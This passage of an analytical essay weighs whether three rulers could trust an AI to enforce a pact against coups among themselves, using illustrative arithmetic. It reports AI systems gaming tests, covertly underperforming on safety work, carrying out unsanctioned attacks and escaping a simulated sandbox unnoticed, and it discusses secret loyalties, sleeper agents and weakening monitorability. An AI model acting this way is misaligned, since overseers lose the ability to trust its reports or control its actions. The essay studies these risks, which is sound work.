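Some invented numbers show how much that distrust might matter. Suppose a plotter values sole power at 1, a secure third of it at 0.58, prison or death at −0.25, and life without a coup at 0.2. If three plotters expect to fight until one is left, each has a one in three chance of sole power. A successful coup is then worth about 0.17 to each of them, which is less than life without a coup, so none would join even if success were certain. If a device guarantees each of them a secure third, the coup is worth joining once its chance of success passes 54 per cent.

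Fear of betrayal deters only people who expect to be among the losers. If each of the three believes they have an even chance of winning the struggle that follows, success is worth 0.375 to each, and they will join a coup that has a 72 per cent chance of working. The juntas Tullock describes seized power even though their members usually turned on one another afterwards. The commitment device would also have to be ready in time. Plotters who don't yet control the army can't put it under an enforcing AI, and on the night of the coup one of them might refuse to hand the army over.

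A reliable device might still leave outsiders better off if rule by three people is much less bad for them than rule by one. If the device raises the chance of a coup from 4 to 6 per cent, for example, outsiders gain only if rule by three is less than two thirds as bad for them as rule by one.

### One ruler, three or thousands

Marginal Revolution's *Personalism and the returns to democracy* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that separates autocracies with working institutions from personalist ones, where power lies with an individual or a small elite. Across eight sets of GDP figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personalism, whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall in growth was concentrated in the personalist regimes. A, B and C would probably fall into the same category as a dictator, so the finding is a reason to want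 institutions but little evidence on whether three rulers are better than one.

Other arguments concern what the rulers would do with their power. A sole ruler may hear only from people, or AI systems, that depend on the ruler's favour. Even one colleague who can safely disagree changes that, so adding a second and third member could bring most of the benefit of hearing disagreement, provided the members don't all think alike. An agreement that protects members from expulsion would help, because a member who fears removal has a reason to flatter.

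Some benefits require a much larger group. Suppose one person in a thousand would use an enormous fortune mainly to help others. A group of three has a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance. Or suppose that everyone cares slightly about some common good, and values a dollar spent on it at a hundredth of a dollar spent on themselves. Three people would lose by agreeing to contribute a dollar each, since each would get only 3 cents' worth of benefit. If two hundred people agreed, each would get two dollars' worth. That deal also depends on people keeping their promises, so the same devices that protect a small clique could let a large group fund a common good.

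Adding powerholders also adds risk. If one person in a million would rather destroy everything than lose an argument, and any powerholder has the means to do it, the risk of including such a person is 0.1 per cent with a thousand powerholders and 63 per cent with a million. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that the best number is well above three, and that the case for many powerholders gives A, B and C little support for keeping power to themselves.

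A trio held together by fear might find it easier to let others in if it could make a binding agreement against expulsions, because that would remove the danger a fourth member poses. The three would still have to approve each newcomer, though, and every new share would come out of theirs.

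## Can the members trust the AI that enforces their agreement?

An agreement that protects every member from expulsion is only as reliable as the AI that enforces it. If A, B and C put their armed machines under the control of an AI that secretly serves C, then A and B have given C everything C would have gained from a successful coup.

Before giving an AI that much power, each member would have to believe four things about it:

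- It will follow the agreed rule in situations that nobody foresaw.
- It has no secret loyalty to another member.
- No faction can retrain or replace it.
- The models that succeed it will follow the same rule.

Years of good behaviour would be weak evidence for any of these, because a disloyal AI could enforce the agreement faithfully until C wanted it broken. The members could look for better evidence by training the AI together, inspecting its weights and training data, holding it in joint custody and letting outsiders audit it. All of these methods have gaps. Nobody can predict a model's future behaviour from its weights, one member could sabotage a joint training run, and any tool that checks the AI needs checking too.

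### How sure a member has to be

Supporters of AI enforcement reply that verification only has to be good enough to make the agreement better than the alternative, which for most members is a struggle they will probably lose.

With the square-root values used earlier, a member with a one in three chance of sole control will accept a one-third share instead if the agreement is at least 58 per cent likely to hold. If the only doubt is whether the AI is honest, and a corrupt AI would leave the member with nothing, then the AI must be at least 58 per cent likely to be honest. A could therefore reasonably sign even if A thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the AI belonged to C.

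Members who are more likely to win the struggle need more assurance that the AI is honest. A member whose chance of winning is p will accept a one-third share only if the chance q that the AI is honest exceeds p√3.

| Member's chance of sole control | Chance of honesty needed to accept a third | Share needed if the AI is 80 per cent likely to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 17 per cent | 2 per cent |
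| 20 per cent | 35 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 33 per cent | 58 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 69 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 87 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Impossible | 77 per cent |

The last column suggests that a larger share could win over a favourite who doubts the AI. Each member needs a share of at least (p/q)², and the shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so some division will satisfy everyone as long as q is at least √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²). If the members' chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, an equal split requires an AI that is 87 per cent likely to be honest, but unequal shares can lower this to 61 per cent. With chances of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, even the best division requires 90 per cent. An agreement made early, while the chances are more even, can therefore rest on a less trustworthy AI than a late one, though methods for checking an AI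 are likely to be worse early on.

These figures depend on how members feel about risk and defeat. A member who valued each extra share equally would have to be certain the AI was trustworthy before trading a one in three chance of everything for a third. If losing to either a rival or a corrupt AI were worth −0.25 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 58 to 50 per cent, because the struggle would also be more frightening. If losing to a rival were still worth −0.25 but losing to a corrupt AI were worth −1, the threshold would rise to 74 per cent.

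The AI must also pass on all four points. If the points were independent, a member with a one in three chance of winning would need to be about 87 per cent sure of each, and a member with an even chance would need to be 96 per cent sure. That is a demanding standard for any method of checking an AI.

The members also won't all know the same things. If C, whose company built the AI, has tampered with it, the agreement will give C everything, so C will sign on almost any terms. An unusually generous offer from C should therefore make A and B more suspicious.

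### Situations nobody foresaw

Suppose members A, B and C have agreed that the machines may not arrest any of them. Member A then catches a dangerous infection, and B and C order the machines to keep A indoors. This might be a sensible precaution or the beginning of a coup, and the agreement doesn't cover quarantine. The AI has to work out what all three would have wanted when they made the agreement, even though B and C are now giving it orders.

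Joint training is the natural remedy. Engineers from all three sides could write hard cases, agree on the answers and train the AI on them. Each side could then test the AI on cases the others had not seen. But the training has to carry over to cases none of them thought of, and the evidence from 2026 on whether it would is mixed.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some alignment training of older versions of Anthropic's Claude carried over to very different situations. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits. This gives A, B and C a reason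 to teach the AI why they want protection from one another, rather than rely on a long list of forbidden acts.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since one kind of training can carry over to new situations even if most kinds don't. But a ruling group might not find out which kind it had used until B and C ordered the quarantine.

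Current models also go beyond their instructions in ways that an enforcing AI must not. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that all of AISI's tests of what models can do turned up models that completed a task by exploiting a flaw in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a more serious case. Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity test in a fully simulated setting, with the safeguards that normally block attacks switched off. The model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. An enforcing AI that exceeded its instructions in this way might lock A in a bunker to protect A from B and C.

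Passing more tests would not settle whether the members can trust the AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) points out that companies report scores on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game these tests. Cotra adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI would try to undermine human control.

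The members could limit the damage with a rule for cases the agreement doesn't cover. The AI could choose the option that is easiest to reverse and that most restricts whoever wants to use force. In the quarantine case, it might leave the decision to a doctor whom A had chosen in advance, and move B and C to another building in the meantime. This would protect A from a hasty mistake, but C could still try to invent a kind of attack that didn't look like force.

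### Searching for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is harder to deal with than a misunderstood rule, because somebody in the group wants it to stay hidden. Forethought notes that researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. It recommends that auditors examine the model itself, its training data and the training code.

Joint training would give A and B access to all three from the start. Their engineers could approve the data before anyone used it, and repeat parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. But existing AI systems would probably do much of this work, and if those were already loyal to C, they could pass that loyalty on to the new AI. A and B would therefore need some tools that C's company had not built.

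Researchers have tried such searches on a small scale. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams without telling them what it was. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only interact with the model from outside, did not. This is a good argument for mutual inspection, although four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

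Automated auditors did worse at auditing the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI investigator identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. Combining the results of many investigations raised the rate to 42 per cent.

We can use these rates to calculate how much a passed audit should raise a member's confidence in the enforcing AI. Suppose the audit never accuses an honest AI, and A initially thinks there is an even chance that the AI is secretly loyal to C. If the audit catches 13 per cent of disloyal AIs, a pass raises A's confidence that the AI is honest from 50 to only 53 per cent, which is below the 58 per cent A needs to sign. A pass raises it to 63 per cent if the audit catches 42 per cent of disloyal AIs, and to 80 per cent if it catches three in four, so A would sign in either case. A member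 with an even chance of winning the struggle needs 87 per cent confidence to sign, which requires an audit that catches about 85 per cent of disloyal AIs.

The task was probably easier in the experiments than it would be for a ruling group. The auditors knew they were in an exercise, and nobody with C's resources had a personal stake in their failure. Repeating the audit would help less than it seems to, because a second team using the same methods is likely to miss the same things.

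### What a careful company can show today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries in unusual detail to show that an AI is safe to rely on. One part covers misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a secret loyalty, is low. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of overall misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

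METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

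The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

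This shouldn't reassure A, B and C, because they need an AI strong enough to stop any two of them and so can't rely on its being too weak to do much harm. Anthropic was also trying to find problems in its own models, whereas C might be trying to hide one.

### Watching the AI at work

Inspection might miss a disloyal AI, but the members could still try to catch it when it first misbehaves. The usual method is to have another AI monitor its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In the AI 2027 scenario, the committee's safety depended partly on models that reasoned in readable English.

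This kind of monitoring is getting harder. In May, drawing on 25 interviews with experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless people acted to preserve them. AISI then tracked this in its pre-release tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

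According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps only if a strong student could solve them in about six minutes or less. GPT-6 Astra could do this for problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

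In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

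OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this trend will continue. The researchers found that better basic training improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that later stages of training could increase their ability to control what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

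Monitoring can still help. In a personal comment on the May report, Jordan Taylor called current oversight "pretty decent" and thought that people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad. A ruling group could also choose an enforcer that was easy to monitor rather than as clever as possible, such as an older, well-studied model that still had to write down its reasoning on hard problems. But C's newest model would then be cleverer than the enforcer and could help C get around it.

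### Keeping the AI out of one faction's hands

Even an honest AI protects A only until somebody changes it. Under joint custody, nobody could retrain the AI, copy it or switch it off without keys from all three members. Needing everyone's consent is less of a burden here than for daily orders, because retraining can usually wait until an absent member returns.

Custody preserves the AI as it is, including any loyalty that the auditors missed, so the members should finish inspecting it before they lock it away. They should also keep C from controlling the equipment for later inspections.

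C might also leave the enforcer alone and build a stronger AI elsewhere. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover every large training run, and the enforcer or an auditor would need to see what C's data centres were doing. C might reasonably object that this would expose the company's most valuable secrets to two rivals. An inspector who reported only whether C had broken the agreement would partly answer that objection, if all three members could find someone they trusted.

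Competing companies have already accepted a common inspector. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, according to *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic went further in October, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

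Critics doubt that an arrangement like this can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it inspects, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority would be weaker in a ruling group if all three members had to agree to dismiss the auditor. But C could still lock the auditor out of a data centre, and A and B would then have to be strong enough to respond.

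An auditor can be useful even without publishing everything. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that the company had removed, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. An auditor with a similar right could tell A that C was withholding something important, even if A never learned what it was. A could then refuse to hand over any more power until C explained.

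### Handing over to the next model

The members can't keep the same enforcer forever if other AI keeps improving. Each replacement would have to pass all the same checks, and the old model would probably help build it.

Small risks add up over several handovers. If each successor has a 95 per cent chance of inheriting the rule intact, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that the rule has survived falls below 58 per cent after 11 handovers, or five and a half years with two new models a year. At 99 per cent, the same drop takes 55 handovers, or more than 27 years. These figures somewhat understate A's reasons to sign, because A would have a third of everything until the rule failed.

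An AI could covertly damage its successor by doing poor work on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses signs that a current model quietly does worse work on AI safety, and warns that a misaligned AI could in this way ensure that the next one was misaligned too. An enforcer secretly loyal to C might similarly test its replacement poorly. The members should therefore have each successor tested by people and systems that the old enforcer does not supervise.

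Competition between versions of the AI adds another difficulty. Mohseni modelled a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. The population stays aligned only while something reliably penalises the misaligned variants, such as monitors that catch them or developers who retire them. A ruling group might have thousands of slightly different copies guarding buildings and running data centres. If the members kept whichever versions seemed most productive, they could gradually select for copies that follow the agreement less strictly. Someone would have to find and retire those copies, which requires the kind of control over the AI that joint custody makes hard to use.

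### Changing the agreement

Locking the AI against tampering also locks in the mistakes of an early agreement. Suppose the agreement gives members A, B and C a third of the data centres each, and a new kind of computer later makes those data centres obsolete. If nobody can amend the agreement, the AI will keep defending A's right to a third of the obsolete data centres while C acquires all the new machines.

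If C alone can amend the agreement, A's share lasts only as long as C allows. C might never use this power, but A would still have to be careful about disagreeing with C on anything. If any two members can amend it, any pair can vote itself the whole prize, and the endless bidding between pairs starts again through amendments.

Requiring unanimity prevents this, but it will also block many good corrections. Suppose each of three members independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a correction the group needs. At least two will support it 90 per cent of the time, but all three will support it only 51 per cent of the time.

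Even if only changes to the ban on expulsion required unanimity, B and C might vote for a new budget that left A's guards without pay, and claim that it had nothing to do with expulsion. If the AI decides whether such measures count as expulsion, it has a constitutional court's power to interpret the agreement and the military force to impose its rulings.

Unanimity also gives B and C a reason to force or trick A into agreeing. They could threaten A's family, or have C's AI persuade A that a dangerous amendment was harmless. A waiting period would help. An amendment that weakened a member's protection could take effect only after a year, and that member could withdraw consent at any time before then. B and C would then have to keep up the threat or the deception for the whole year. Amendments that strengthened everyone's protection could take effect at once.

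Whether to allow amendments depends on which is the greater danger, a mistake that nobody can correct or an amendment passed with forced or faked consent. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that the agreement contains a ruinous mistake, and that the members would correct half of such mistakes by unanimous vote. An agreement that nobody can amend then survives 85 per cent of the time. One that all three members can amend together does better only if the chance that someone forces or fakes a member's consent is below about 8 per cent. Members who already have reason to fear one another may find it hard to keep the risk that low, because a member who refuses to sign is protected only by the AI whose rules the others want to change.
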